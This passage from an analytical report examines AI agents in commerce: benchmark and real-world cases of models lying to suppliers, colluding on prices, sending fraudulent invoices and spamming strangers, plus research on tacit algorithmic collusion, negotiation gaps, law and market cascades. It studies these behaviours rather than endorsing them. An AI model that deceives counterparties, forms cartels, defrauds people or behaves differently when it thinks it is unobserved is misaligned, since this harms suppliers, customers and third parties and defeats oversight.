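TechFeed also notes that Anthropic had just described Opus 5 as having the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. Both findings could be accurate, because a developer's tests cover many ordinary situations, while the Arena offers a large reward for one kind of dishonesty and no punishment. A model that rarely deceives overall could still deceive often under those conditions, just as KataGo had a high overall win rate but lost nearly every game to one opponent.

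### Newer models that lie without colluding

In its September 2026 round, Andon tested three more models. All three deceived suppliers, but none took part in a cartel. Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times.

Opus 5.5 had been paying one supplier about 1.2 times its own estimate of the normal price for each product. It decided to tell a new supplier that it had been paying 0.95 times that estimate, so it multiplied its real prices by about 0.79. Its email claimed that its previous distributor had charged these lower prices "for months", although it had used that distributor for only about three weeks. In another run, it was paying $1.35 for a can of soda and asked for $1.00, which the supplier refused. It then told a competing supplier that it was already paying $1.00, and the competitor matched that price, saving it 35 cents a can, or 26%.

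These cases are the same as Ann inventing a buyer. A hard bargainer could have asked the new supplier for $1.00 and threatened to go elsewhere, but Opus 5.5 claimed to be paying a price it had failed to get. Similarly, Grok 4.7 asked a wholesaler charging $2.55 to match $2.45, and two steps later told another supplier that the wholesaler was charging $2.45.

Grok 4.7 also wrote into its notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments. GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model Andon had seen lie to suppliers. It kept goods it had not been charged for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw.

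| Model | Average single-player balance | Lies to suppliers | Price-fixing in the Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | None found | Not reported |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Yes | No |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Yes | Yes, in all six games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Yes | No |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | None found | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Yes | No |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Just over $8,000 | Yes | Yes |

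Astra earned the most, and Andon says it never lied. Deception is therefore not necessary for a high score, though it may have raised the scores of the models that used it. Finding out would require running the same model with and without the lies. Comparing Opus 5 with Opus 5.5 can't answer this, because the versions differ in other ways and the leaderboard's margin for Opus 5 alone, ±$2,094, is larger than the gap between their scores.

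The table also shows little sign that models consistently become more or less honest as they improve. OpenAI's highest-earning model told no lies that Andon could find, but its second-highest earner told several. Anthropic's models stopped colluding between July and September but kept inventing quotes. A company that has tested one version of an agent therefore cannot assume that the next will treat its suppliers the same way.

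### Whether the models were only playing a game

The most serious objection to these results is that the models knew they were in a simulation. If nobody can be hurt, inventing a quote may be closer to bluffing in poker than to defrauding a supplier. Andon also told each model to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance, which encouraged ruthless play. And since the simulated management never punished anyone, the agents had no reason to expect any consequence from cheating except losing a competitor's trust.

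Inc. Russia reports that Andon's researchers acknowledged that the models were aware of the simulation, and that they regard Vending-Bench as a source of individual observations more than a firm basis for ranking models by trustworthiness. But Andon co-founder Lukas Petersson argues that the artificial setting is no reason to dismiss the results. He says that people usually know the difference between a game and real life, and that nobody has shown that current models do.

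His point is stronger when an agent makes many deals. Suppose an agent lies in half of the deals it believes are simulated and in none it believes are real. If it mistakes one real deal in a hundred for a simulation, it will lie in 0.5% of real deals, or 5,000 in a million. Its owner might not see a problem in a small trial.

The objection also applies to good behaviour, so anyone who discounts Opus 5's cartels because of the simulation should also discount Opus 4.8's honesty. A model might be honest only because it suspects it is being watched. AI Engineer (2026), reporting on a talk by Petersson, leaves open whether the test predicts agents' conduct towards real customers or only their conduct when they think no one will be harmed.

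Knowing about the simulation can't be the whole explanation, because models in the same test behaved very differently. The best answer to the objection would be evidence from real businesses, and a little exists. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a 72-hour experiment in which seven leading models each received $300, a computer and the instruction to make as much money as possible. Together they earned nothing and lost nearly $3,200, mostly on the cost of running the models.

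One of the seven, Qwen 3.8, sent so many emails that service providers blocked it. It then used a payment service to send strangers invoices totaling $12,431 for work it had not done. Bottleneck Labs cancelled all the invoices immediately. Another, Grok 4.5, collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses from an online forum and sent them so many messages that one recipient complained publicly.

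Billing people for imaginary work is worse than anything Andon found with its vending machines, because no rule of the marketplace allowed it and the recipients had not agreed to deal with the agent at all. The case is weak evidence of how often agents do this, since it comes from the company's own account of a short experiment in which the other agents were mostly idle. But it shows that an AI agent told only to make money can make fraudulent demands on real people. The agent was also bad at business, which suggests that AI agents can harm others without superhuman skill.

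### Stronger and weaker agents in Project Deal

A person can also lose out without anyone lying, if the other side's agent negotiates better. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested this with real possessions. In short interviews in December 2025, Claude asked 69 Anthropic employees what they wanted to sell and buy, and at what prices. Each employee had a $100 budget. Agents then posted listings, haggled and made deals on the company's messaging system for a week, without consulting the people they represented.

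The agents did this four times in parallel, with the same people and goods. In two versions, everyone's agent was Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each agent was equally likely to be Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Participants did not know that the models differed. After they filled in a survey on all four sets of results, Anthropic revealed that one of the all-Opus versions was the real one. Its 186 deals, worth just over $4,000, went ahead.

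People represented by Opus completed about two more deals than those represented by Haiku (*p* = 0.001). They also got better prices:

| Comparison | Estimated advantage of Opus | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Price received as a seller, same item | $2.68 more | 0.030 |
| Price paid as a buyer, same item | $2.45 less | 0.015 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Satisfaction with each deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 points higher | 0.378 |

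The average price was $20.05, so the weaker agent cost its user 12% or 13% of a typical price, whether it was buying or selling. In one case, an Opus agent sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38.

Anthropic assigned the models at random, but the agents chose their own trading partners, so the price estimates may partly reflect Opus's skill at finding keen buyers rather than its skill at haggling. The user of the weaker agent would be worse off in either case.

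Users' instructions made little difference. Some participants told their agents to be friendly and others told them to start with very low offers, but aggressive buyers did not pay less. Aggressive sellers received about $6 more per item, almost entirely because they had asked for higher prices to begin with. Anthropic notes that earlier research by Imas, Lee and Misra found that users' instructions did have an effect. If Anthropic's result holds more widely, a person with a weak agent can't make up for it by telling the agent to bargain harder.

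Anthropic also concludes that people with weaker agents did not notice their disadvantage. On a scale where 4 means fair to both sides, participants rated deals made by Opus 4.05 on average and deals made by Haiku 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed version and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could easily be chance.

The second result is weaker than it sounds because it comes from only 28 people. The data are compatible with anything from about 42% to 76% of users preferring the stronger agent, so many people may have noticed a difference. The fairness ratings are better evidence, and they are easy to explain. Someone who sells a broken bicycle for $38 has no way of knowing that another agent would have got $65. A lie is easier to discover, because a buyer can later check the facts or compare notes with a competitor.

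Anthropic, which makes both models, ran Project Deal among colleagues who knew one another and had little reason to cheat. Even so, the agents sometimes made things up. While arranging for one employee to spend a day with another's dog, an agent wrote that it had been busy moving into a new home. Anthropic thinks the agent was imitating a person chatting online. The remark was harmless, but the same habit in a sale would produce misrepresentations that nobody had planned.

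### How much a weaker agent costs its user

A larger set of simulated negotiations supports the same conclusion. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) had nine language models bargain over 50 real products (electronics, vehicles and property). Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost. Each pair of models negotiated over every product with five different buyer budgets, ranging from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the wholesale cost.

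To measure the effect of pairing a stronger agent with a weaker one, the researchers compared pairs on 39 negotiations that every pair had completed. DeepSeek-R1 was the strong agent, and the baseline was DeepSeek-R1 bargaining with itself.

| Weaker agent | Extra paid when it was the buyer | Revenue lost when it was the seller |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2.1% | 14.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.1% | 7.6% |
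| Qwen2.5 14B | 1.1% | 6.9% |

The average payment in the baseline was $1.42 million because the sample included property, so even the 2.1% paid by GPT-3.5's users came to almost $30,000. The figures for sellers understate the harm. Zhu, Sun and colleagues describe these figures as lost profit, but the figures measure the fall in the sale price. The seller's costs stay the same, so profit falls by a larger percentage than the price. If a dealer pays $800 for something that would normally sell for $1,000, selling it for 14.1% less reduces the profit from $200 to $59, a loss of about 70%.

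Buyers lost less here than in Project Deal. One likely reason is that both sides could see a retail price, which limits how much a seller can ask, while a second-hand bicycle has no official price. The weak models here are also old, so Project Deal is the better guide to more recent ones. But the effect went in the same direction in both studies. In a further test of six sizes of the same Qwen model, the larger ones generally got better prices both as buyers and as sellers.

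Some of the weaker agents' losses came from breaking their own users' instructions. As a buyer, Qwen2.5 7B went over its budget in 11.8% of cases, compared with 1.7% for DeepSeek-R1. As a seller, Qwen2.5 7B accepted less than the wholesale cost in 7.9% of cases. Most of these failures occurred when the buyer's budget was very low, so users with the least money were the most likely to end up with a purchase they couldn't afford.

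Other losses came from agents that revealed too much. The researchers had told buyer agents not to disclose their budgets unless necessary, but sellers often asked, and many buyers answered. The sellers then aimed for the full budget, even when it was above the retail price, and some buyers agreed to pay it. A seller in such a case is bargaining hard without lying. A person might refuse to answer or walk away, but an agent that reveals its user's private information leaves the user with almost no bargaining power.

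Buyer agents with large budgets also seemed to bargain less. The average discount was almost nine percentage points smaller at the largest budget than at the smallest, where discounts were highest. Part of that gap is built into the test, because a buyer who can't afford the retail price can only buy at a discount. But at budgets equal to or above the retail price, agents tended to accept the first offer they could afford, despite instructions to get the lowest price possible.

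Zhu, Sun and colleagues are particularly concerned about shoppers who use small models on their phones to bargain with large merchants running powerful models on remote servers. A merchant can compare thousands of sales and replace an agent that gets poor prices, while a shopper may buy one car in five years. Competition between merchants would give shoppers some protection, since an agent that checks several sellers doesn't have to out-negotiate any of them. But the agent has to check, and in the Magentic Marketplace experiments even strong models often took the first offer.

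## Collusion between pricing and trading systems

Using an agent to check several merchants protects a shopper only as long as the merchants compete. If their pricing systems all keep prices high, the agent can compare every offer, bargain well and still overpay. This can happen even when every pricing system is doing what it was installed to do, which is to earn its owner a profit.

Better pricing may even make this outcome more likely. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) cites research by Han, Huffman and Liu in which managers with strong cognitive skills favoured keeping prices high, while those with weaker skills favoured undercutting competitors and overestimated what it would earn them. The second group charged less, fought more price wars and made less profit. Customers gained from those mistakes, and software that prices better than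 most managers would make fewer of them.

### Cartels, parallel pricing and tacit collusion

Suppose Ann and Ben own the only two petrol stations in a town. If they agree to charge 20 cents a litre more than they otherwise would, they have formed a *cartel*, as did the vending-machine agents that fixed prices by email. If instead the wholesale price rises by five cents and both stations pass it on, the result is *parallel pricing*, in which their prices move together but neither station charges more than competition allows.

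In *tacit collusion*, Ann and Ben never discuss prices, but each keeps their price above the competitive level, which here means the equilibrium price in a single round. They do this because each expects the other to respond to a price cut by cutting too.

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) argues that high prices alone don't prove collusion. There must also be a pattern of rewards for high prices and punishments for cuts. The paper cites an earlier experiment by Waltman and Kaymak, in which learning programs restricted output, and so raised prices, most strongly when they had no memory and no interest in future profit. Such programs can't punish rivals, so they may have failed to learn the best strategy. The distinction matters because a firm will probably soon replace a program that misses easy profits, but not one that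 colludes successfully.

### How the threat of a price war keeps prices high

Suppose the two stations earn $1,000 a day in total at the high price and split it equally. Their petrol is identical, and drivers always go to the cheaper station. If Ann cuts her price by a fraction of a cent, she takes almost the whole $1,000 that day. Ben then cuts his price to cost, and neither of them makes any profit from then on.

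Whether Ann gains by cutting her price depends on her *discount factor*, δ, which is how much a dollar of profit tomorrow is worth to her today. If she keeps her price high, her profits are worth 500 + 500δ + 500δ² + … = 500/(1 − δ). If she cuts it, she gets 1,000 once. So she keeps her price high if 500/(1 − δ) ≥ 1,000, or δ ≥ 1/2.

With three stations, Ann's daily share falls to $333, but a price cut still brings in $1,000. The condition becomes δ ≥ 2/3. For *n* stations it is δ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*, so each new competitor makes collusion harder to sustain.

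A cut is also more tempting if the others might not notice it. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, derive the condition for two firms when a rival detects a cut with probability ρ:

δ ≥ (π<sub>D</sub> − π<sub>C</sub>) / (π<sub>D</sub> − π<sub>C</sub> + ρ(π<sub>C</sub> − π<sub>N</sub>))

Here π<sub>D</sub> is the profit from undercutting, π<sub>C</sub> the profit from collusion and π<sub>N</sub> the profit under competition. For Ann these are $1,000, $500 and zero. If Ben always notices undercutting, the threshold is 1/2 as before. If he notices it only half the time, the threshold rises to 2/3, the same as if a third station had opened.

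Impatience is unlikely to stop software from colluding. A firm that discounts future profits at 10% a year and changes its prices daily has a discount factor of about 0.9997, which satisfies the condition for sustaining collusion even with thousands of competitors. But meeting the condition means only that high prices can last once every firm charges them and expects a price cut to be punished. Charging the competitive price every day is also an equilibrium. The theory does not predict which equilibrium a particular set of programs will reach, so researchers have to run the programs to find out.

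### Programs that learned to collude by trial and error

Calvano and colleagues put pairs of *Q-learning* programs in a simulated market. Q-learning is a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each program keeps a table with a row for every situation it may face and a column for every price it may charge. A cell, *Q*(*s*, *a*), holds an estimate of the total discounted profit from charging price *a* in situation *s* and choosing the best prices afterwards. After each round, the program updates the cell it has just used:

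*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← (1 − α)*Q*(*s*, *a*) + α[π + δ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)]

The profit from the round is π, the new situation is *s*′, and α controls how far one result shifts the old estimate. Suppose a cell holds $4.00, the program earns $0.30, and the best cell in the row for *s*′ holds $4.20. With δ at 0.95, the result of this round implies a value of $0.30 + 0.95 × $4.20, or $4.29. With α at 0.15, the program moves its estimate 15% of the way from $4.00 to $4.29, to about $4.04.

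The program usually charges the price with the highest estimate, but it sometimes picks a price at random to learn about the alternatives. Its current situation includes the prices that both sellers charged in the last round, so it can learn to respond to a price cut. Calvano and colleagues gave the programs no knowledge of the market, no way to communicate and no instruction to collude.

The programs settled on prices somewhat below the monopoly level but well above the competitive one. When one program cut its price, the other temporarily cut its own in response, and prices then gradually returned to their earlier level. This punishment is milder than the endless price war in the petrol example, but it also deters price cuts. Collusion weakened as the number of sellers rose, though it remained substantial with three or four. It also persisted despite differences between the sellers and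 random changes in the market.

Calvano and colleagues acknowledge that the programs learned very slowly. They typically needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle down, although they began raising prices much earlier. At one price change an hour, 200,000 rounds would take about 23 years. Fish and colleagues add that competitors could easily exploit such programs.

Other learning methods are less prone to collusion. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, paired seven standard learning algorithms in every combination, in a market where the cheapest seller takes all the customers. After 10 million rounds, prices were competitive in 25 of the 28 pairings. The clearest exception was two copies of an algorithm called UCB, whose prices were close to the maximum allowed. The seven did not include Q-learning, and undercutting is more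 profitable in this market than in Calvano and colleagues' market, where customers have preferences between products. Even so, the result is evidence against the idea that any program trained to maximise profit will end up colluding.

### German petrol stations

The best-known evidence from a real market comes from a 2024 study of German petrol stations by Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu. They found that in places with two competing stations, profit margins rose after both had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had (summarised in Lee, 2026, *Who Leads and Who Collects*).

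The contrast helps rule out the harmless explanation that the software simply forecast demand better, because a station should then have earned more whether or not its competitor had the software too. Tacit collusion would explain why margins rose only when both stations had it. But the stations chose when to adopt the software, so something else about those towns may have changed at the same time. We also can't tell from margins whether the programs punished price cuts, which Calvano and colleagues consider essential to collusion.

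Fish and colleagues also cite research by Adams, Fang, Liu and Wang that found American firms' markups grew faster after they adopted AI pricing. Collusion could explain this, but so could software that is simply good at finding out what customers will pay. Lee mentions another possibility, studied by Brown and MacKay, which is that prices can rise for all sellers when one has faster pricing technology than the rest.

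### Language models as price setters

A firm can use a language model to set prices without training it on the market first, which avoids the main practical obstacle to using Q-learning. Fish and colleagues had two copies of GPT-4 set prices in Calvano and colleagues' market for 300 rounds. They gave each copy the last 100 rounds of prices, its own sales and profits, and the notes it had written for itself. They did not tell it how demand worked or that its competitor was a computer.

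The instructions came in two versions, both of which made long-run profit the top priority. One repeated the profit goal, while the other encouraged bold experiments and mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. Over 21 runs with each version, prices ended above the competitive level with both. The version that repeated the profit goal led to much higher prices than the other and to profits close to the monopoly level.

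A regulator reading either set of instructions would find nothing about collusion. The agents given the first set knew that a lower price would sell more, and said so when asked, so they did not set high prices out of ignorance.

Fish and colleagues then looked for a cause in the agents' written plans. Only 239 of 88,419 sentences mentioned a price war, but 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such plans affected prices, the researchers rewound each run to an early round, replaced one agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let the agent choose again. The agent then set a substantially higher price, which shows that such plans can raise prices. But the agents seldom wrote about price wars, so the test doesn't show how much of the original effect the plans explain.

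The price records add to the evidence. When one agent cut its price, the other tended to cut too, and the response faded over several rounds. That resembles the punishments in the Q-learning experiment. Fish and colleagues report similar results with the much newer GPT-5.2.

Firms can also avoid competing by splitting up a market. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which firms run by language models could sell several products. Without communicating, they came to specialise in different ones. The paper also describes a form of tacit collusion between online platforms and their sellers, who independently learn strategies that exploit the biases of AI shopping agents.

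### Differences between sellers that weaken collusion

Experiments with two copies of one model may exaggerate the danger, because real competitors differ in their goals, data and software. Keppo and colleagues tested these differences one at a time. Their agents used a 32-billion-parameter version of the open model DeepSeek-R1, in the same kind of market as before. They ran each combination ten times, with up to 1,000 rounds per run. Patient agents had a discount factor of 0.95, and short-sighted agents considered only the current round.

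| Sellers | Price | Above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | $1.80 | 22% |
| Two short-sighted agents | $1.47 | 0% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | $1.62 | 10% |
| Only one can see its rival's past prices | $1.58 | 7% |
| Language model and a Q-learning program that is still learning | $1.58 | 8% |
| Language model and a Q-learning program that has stopped learning | $1.51 | 2% |
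| Larger and smaller language model | $1.78 | 21% |
| Three patient agents | $2.00 | 46% |
| Four patient agents | $1.63 | 23% |
| Five patient agents | $1.51 | 15% |

Most differences between two sellers lowered prices, as the theory predicts for differences in patience and in the ability to notice a rival's price cuts, but a difference in model size did not. The larger model set a high price early and the smaller one learned to follow it, although they took more than twice as long to settle as two models of equal size.

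The last three percentages differ from the paper's 36%, 11% and 3% because Keppo and colleagues compared every price with $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. With the same demand and costs, the competitive price falls as sellers are added, to about $1.37 for three, $1.33 for four and $1.31 for five. Three agents therefore did even better than the paper suggests. Their price of $2.00 is exactly what a monopolist selling all three products would charge for each. It is also a round number, which may have made it easier to agree on without talking.

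The correction makes the results for larger markets less reassuring. Keppo and colleagues conclude that collusion failed with five sellers because prices never settled. But the $1.51 is the average of the lowest prices in the final round, so even the cheapest seller charged 15% too much. The figures for Q-learning programs are also final lowest prices, and customers of the other seller paid more.

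The researchers repeated some of the tests with GPT-5-mini, five times each. Two patient agents charged $2.31, well above the monopoly price of about $1.92. The price fell to $2.00 when one agent was short-sighted and to $2.09 when only one could see its rival's prices. Differences between the agents again weakened collusion, but customers still paid more than a monopolist would have charged. The "fragility" in the paper's title is a real tendency, but it may give buyers very little protection.

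### Markets with models from several companies

Lee tested another kind of difference, in which competing firms buy their models from different companies. Lee used cheap models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek, each set to the least reasoning it allowed. Four firms competed for 200 rounds in each run, and Lee ran each of 11 combinations of models 20 times. The competitive price was $1.33 and the monopoly price was $2.05. Lee measured profit with the same index as the tests of manipulated pricing agents, taken from Calvano and colleagues. On this index, 0 means normal competition and 1 means full monopoly profit.

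| Models running the four firms | Profit index | Average price | Runs that settled, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 | $1.91 | 19 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | $2.29 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | $1.51 | 14 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | $2.62 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | $2.08 | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | $1.82 | 14 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | $1.56 | 16 |
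| One of each | 0.02 | $1.41 | 5 |

The profit index can mislead. In most runs of the GPT markets, prices drifted so high that customers stopped buying, which hurt both the firms and their customers, so the markets' negative score could be mistaken for a sign of fierce competition. Prices also stuck at $3.00 in four of the all-Gemini runs because every Gemini agent opened at that price.

Mixing models did not reliably lower prices. The average index was 0.31 across all the mixed markets and 0.40 where every firm used the same model, a difference that could easily be due to chance. DeepSeek seemed to charge more when it competed with two Gemini firms, and Claude seemed to charge less when it competed with DeepSeek. Only the market with one firm using each model was clearly less profitable than the average single-model market. The evidence for the two-model combinations is weaker, because none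 of their effects remained statistically significant after Lee corrected for the number of comparisons.

The firms that charged less gained more than the firms that kept prices up. When Gemini competed with DeepSeek, the Gemini firms charged $1.85 and the DeepSeek firms $1.79. Because of this six-cent difference, more than a quarter of the possible gain from collusion shifted to the DeepSeek firms. After round 30, Gemini lowered its price only 22% of the time when a competitor had just undercut it, and Claude did so 18% of the time.

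This is weak evidence of collusion by Calvano and colleagues' definition, because the agents so often left a price cut unpunished. Prices stayed high partly because the agents had stopped reacting. Customers pay the same whether or not this is collusion, but the difference affects how long high prices would last. A new competitor that undercut such agents could win customers for a long time before they responded.

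### One model, two ways of using it

Bichler and colleagues found that the same language model can compete or keep prices high depending on how a firm sets it up. In one arrangement, the model received the full history of its rival's prices and set a new price every round. In another, it received only a summary of its own results, and every 25 or 50 rounds it produced a set of probabilities from which a program drew each price. Customers got 15% of the total gains from trade when two sellers used the first arrangement and 95% when they used the second.

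The researchers changed each feature separately in the market with differentiated products to find out which was responsible. Making the model choose from a list of prices, or give probabilities instead of a single price, left prices at about the monopoly level. Hiding the rival's prices and summarising the history each cut the index roughly in half, and doing both lowered it further. This supports Keppo and colleagues' finding that collusion depends heavily on what sellers know about one another.

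But hiding prices does not always work. In one run, an agent that couldn't see its rival's price noticed that it kept making sales at higher and higher prices, and it followed the rival upwards. Prices were lower than in a similar run where both agents could see each other's prices, but still far above the competitive level. Bichler and colleagues ran each of these mixed markets only once, so the results show what can happen but not how often. The same is true of a run in which four identical agents all held the maximum price, a result that conflicts with Keppo and colleagues' finding that four sellers struggle to collude.

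Competition may lead firms to adopt these systems. Against four standard learning algorithms, the agent with summarised information earned 71% to 72% of the two sellers' combined profit, mostly by undercutting slower rivals. Customers did fairly well in those markets. But if rivals respond by buying language-model agents of their own, the agents may keep prices up instead of cutting them.

Firms also choose the data and instructions that their agents receive. If a firm earns more when its agent can see every competitor's price, it has a reason to provide those prices. Keppo and colleagues leave open whether firms would deliberately make their systems more alike to collude. Their experiments therefore show which differences between systems would protect buyers, but not whether those differences will last once firms know how much profit they lose by keeping them.

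None of these simulations allowed new sellers to enter. In a real market, high prices attract competitors, and a manager may overrule the software to win back customers. Both effects are weakest where entry is slow or expensive.

### Trading programs that hold back

Traders can collude by buying less than they otherwise would. Suppose Ann and Ben both learn that a share priced at $100 is worth $112, and every 1,000 shares they buy raises the price by $1. For simplicity, they pay the final price for all their shares.

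| Shares Ann buys | Shares Ben buys | Final price | Ann's profit | Ben's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 4,000 | $108.00 | $16,000 | $16,000 |
| 3,000 | 3,000 | $106.00 | $18,000 | $18,000 |
| 4,500 | 3,000 | $107.50 | $20,250 | $13,500 |

The first row is the competitive equilibrium. Both traders would do better by buying only 3,000 shares, but then each could gain by buying more. They will hold back only if they expect that buying more now would lead to fiercer competition later. If one deviation ended their restraint for good, a discount factor of 0.53 would be enough to sustain it.

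The people who sell to Ann and Ben lose $2 a share, since they receive $106 instead of $108. Other investors also learn less from the market, because the price reflects only half of the good news instead of the two-thirds it would reflect under competition.

In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji used Q-learning programs to simulate informed traders of this kind. Fish and colleagues report that the programs sustained profits above the competitive level. They could do so in two ways. In one, which is tacit collusion in the full sense, the programs learned to treat an unusually large price movement as a sign that someone had traded too much, and responded by trading aggressively themselves.

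Trading programs can also end up colluding without punishing each other. Suppose a program makes a large trade that would normally be profitable, but a random price movement turns it into a loss. The program lowers its estimate of that trade's profit and seldom tries it again, so the estimate stays too low. If all the programs do this, they all trade too cautiously and earn more than they would under competition.

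This second mechanism complicates Calvano and colleagues' argument that firms would soon drop programs that fail to find the best strategy. When all the programs make the same mistake and the firms profit from it, a firm that judges its program by its earnings will see nothing wrong. A rival with a better learning method could exploit the mistake, but only if it looked for it.

There is little direct evidence on whether programs collude in real trading. Fish and colleagues note that Gary Gensler, as chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, pointed to signs of cooperation between machines in high-frequency trading. Real exchanges are noisier than these simulations and have many more kinds of trader, which should make it harder for programs to tell whether a price move came from a rival's aggressive trading or from ordinary news.

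### Why competition law has trouble with tacit collusion

Competition law in most countries prohibits agreements between competitors, but not high prices as such. In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act covers contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. European Union law also covers "concerted practices", which involve coordination between firms that falls short of an agreement. A firm may watch its competitors' prices and respond to them on its own. Courts could hardly forbid this, since firms have to do it to compete.

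Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues point out in a separate policy article that some uses of algorithms raise no new legal issue. If Ann and Ben agree on a price and use software to enforce it, they have formed an ordinary cartel. The law has a gap when programs arrive at high prices independently. In Fish and colleagues' experiment, an investigator would find two instructions to maximise profit and no messages between the firms.

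American authorities have made the most progress against software that several competitors share. The Justice Department accused RealPage, which sells a program that recommends rents to landlords, of basing its recommendations on confidential data from competing landlords. According to Keppo and colleagues, the proposed settlement, published in 2026, targets this use of competitors' nonpublic information. In their own experiment, prices fell when one seller lost access to its rival's price history, which supports the reasoning behind the settlement.

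Two state laws signed in October 2025 go further. New York's law restricts landlords' use of software that gathers data from several owners and recommends rents, even if the data is public. California's law covers all industries and prohibits firms from using a shared pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, and from pressuring others to follow the algorithm's recommendations. The law also makes suing easier, because a complaint no longer has to include facts that tend to rule out independent action.

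These measures cover shared programs or shared pools of data. They would not clearly apply if Ann and Ben each set up their own agent and each agent read the prices on the competitor's sign. It is less certain whether they would apply if both agents ran on the same commercial language model.

Prosecutors have signalled that firms can't simply blame the software. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, a senior official in the Justice Department's antitrust division, who said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance." He was talking about whether firms understand their own pricing technology, and prosecutors must still prove an agreement.

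Even if lawmakers dropped that requirement, they would have to decide which firm to hold responsible. Lee's results suggest that the firm whose agent leads prices up may gain the least, while a firm that only followed may gain the most. Punishing the leader would miss most of the profit, but the follower is the firm with the lower price.

British regulators have identified the risk but have not proposed new rules. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum brings together the UK's regulators for competition, financial services, data protection and communications. On 31 March 2026 it published *The Future of Agentic AI*. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, the paper warns that language-model agents in simulated markets have reached prices above the competitive level without anyone telling them to. The commentary advises firms that use agents for pricing to monitor those agents closely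 and expect questions from regulators.

The forum stressed that its paper was not a statement of policy, and it mainly proposed more research and discussion. It also considers existing regulation adequate. According to the Mondaq commentary, that view is in tension with the kinds of harm the paper describes. The tension is clear for tacit collusion, because a regulator could monitor a pricing agent closely, confirm that it was keeping prices high and still find no agreement to prosecute.

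## Market instability when many systems react alike

Trading systems can do damage in minutes without colluding, even if each one is doing what its owner wants. If many of them sell when prices fall, their sales push prices down further and trigger more selling.

### How sensible rules add up to a crash

As an illustration with made-up numbers, suppose Ann's fund limits its losses by selling $5 million of shares for every 1% the market falls, and every $100 million of shares sold lowers the market by 1%. If only Ann's fund has this rule, a 1% fall leads to a further fall of 0.05%, which nobody would notice.

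If ten funds follow the same rule, a 1% fall triggers $50 million of sales and a further fall of 0.5%. That fall triggers another of 0.25%, and so on. Let *g* be the further fall, in percentage points, that follows each one-point fall. A 1% shock then leads to a total fall of 1 + *g* + *g*² + … = 1/(1 − *g*) per cent.

| Funds with the rule | *g* | Total fall after a 1% shock |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 1.05% |
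| 10 | 0.5 | 2% |
| 18 | 0.9 | 10% |
| 19 | 0.95 | 20% |
| 20 | 1 | No floor |

At *g* = 1, every fall causes another of the same size, and prices stop falling only when something outside the formula changes, such as sellers running out of shares. The last few funds add far more to the total fall than the first few, and the nineteenth doubles it. But the nineteenth fund's rule is no riskier than Ann's, and testing it alone would give the same reassuring result.

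Buyers have the opposite effect. A fund that buys $5 million of shares for every 1% fall reduces *g* by 0.05, so eight such funds would lower *g* from 0.9 to 0.5 in a market with 18 sellers. If those eight switched off their systems, the same shock would cause a fall of 10% instead of 2%. The market also becomes more fragile if less selling is enough to move prices. If $50 million lowered the market by 1%, ten funds with Ann's rule would bring *g* to 1.

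Borrowing often forces careful investors to follow such a rule. Suppose Ben's fund owns $100 million of bonds, bought with $20 million of its own money and $80 million it borrowed. Its lender doesn't allow it to hold bonds worth more than five times its own money. If bond prices fall by 1%, the bonds are worth $99 million and the fund's own money shrinks to $19 million. Five times $19 million is $95 million, so Ben has to sell $4 million of bonds just after their price has fallen.

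This already happens without AI. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) describes hedge funds that borrow to pursue similar strategies in several countries' government bonds. Market intelligence suggested their sales contributed to a rise in French borrowing costs. The effects on other markets were limited, but the Bank warns that in a severe crisis such sales could amplify price falls and spread losses to the banks that lend to the funds.

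### Error, collusion and manipulation

Other causes can make prices move just as violently, but they call for different remedies.

| Cause | Example | What an inspector would find at one firm |
|---|---|---|
| Similar reactions | Eighteen funds sell after the same fall | A sensible limit on losses |
| Error | A bug makes a program send the same order thousands of times | Software that does not do what the firm intended |
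| Collusion | Traders hold back because they expect rivals to punish aggressive trading | Restraint that pays only if rivals hold back too |
| Manipulation | A trader places large sell orders, intending to cancel them, to frighten others into selling | A strategy that works by misleading others |

Firms that collude or manipulate markets profit if they succeed, so they have a reason to continue. But when many funds react alike and sell at once, most of the sellers lose money. Each would prefer that the others had not sold, but none can stop prices from falling by refusing to sell. Fixing bugs and punishing cheats would therefore not remove this danger.

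### The Flash Crash of 2010

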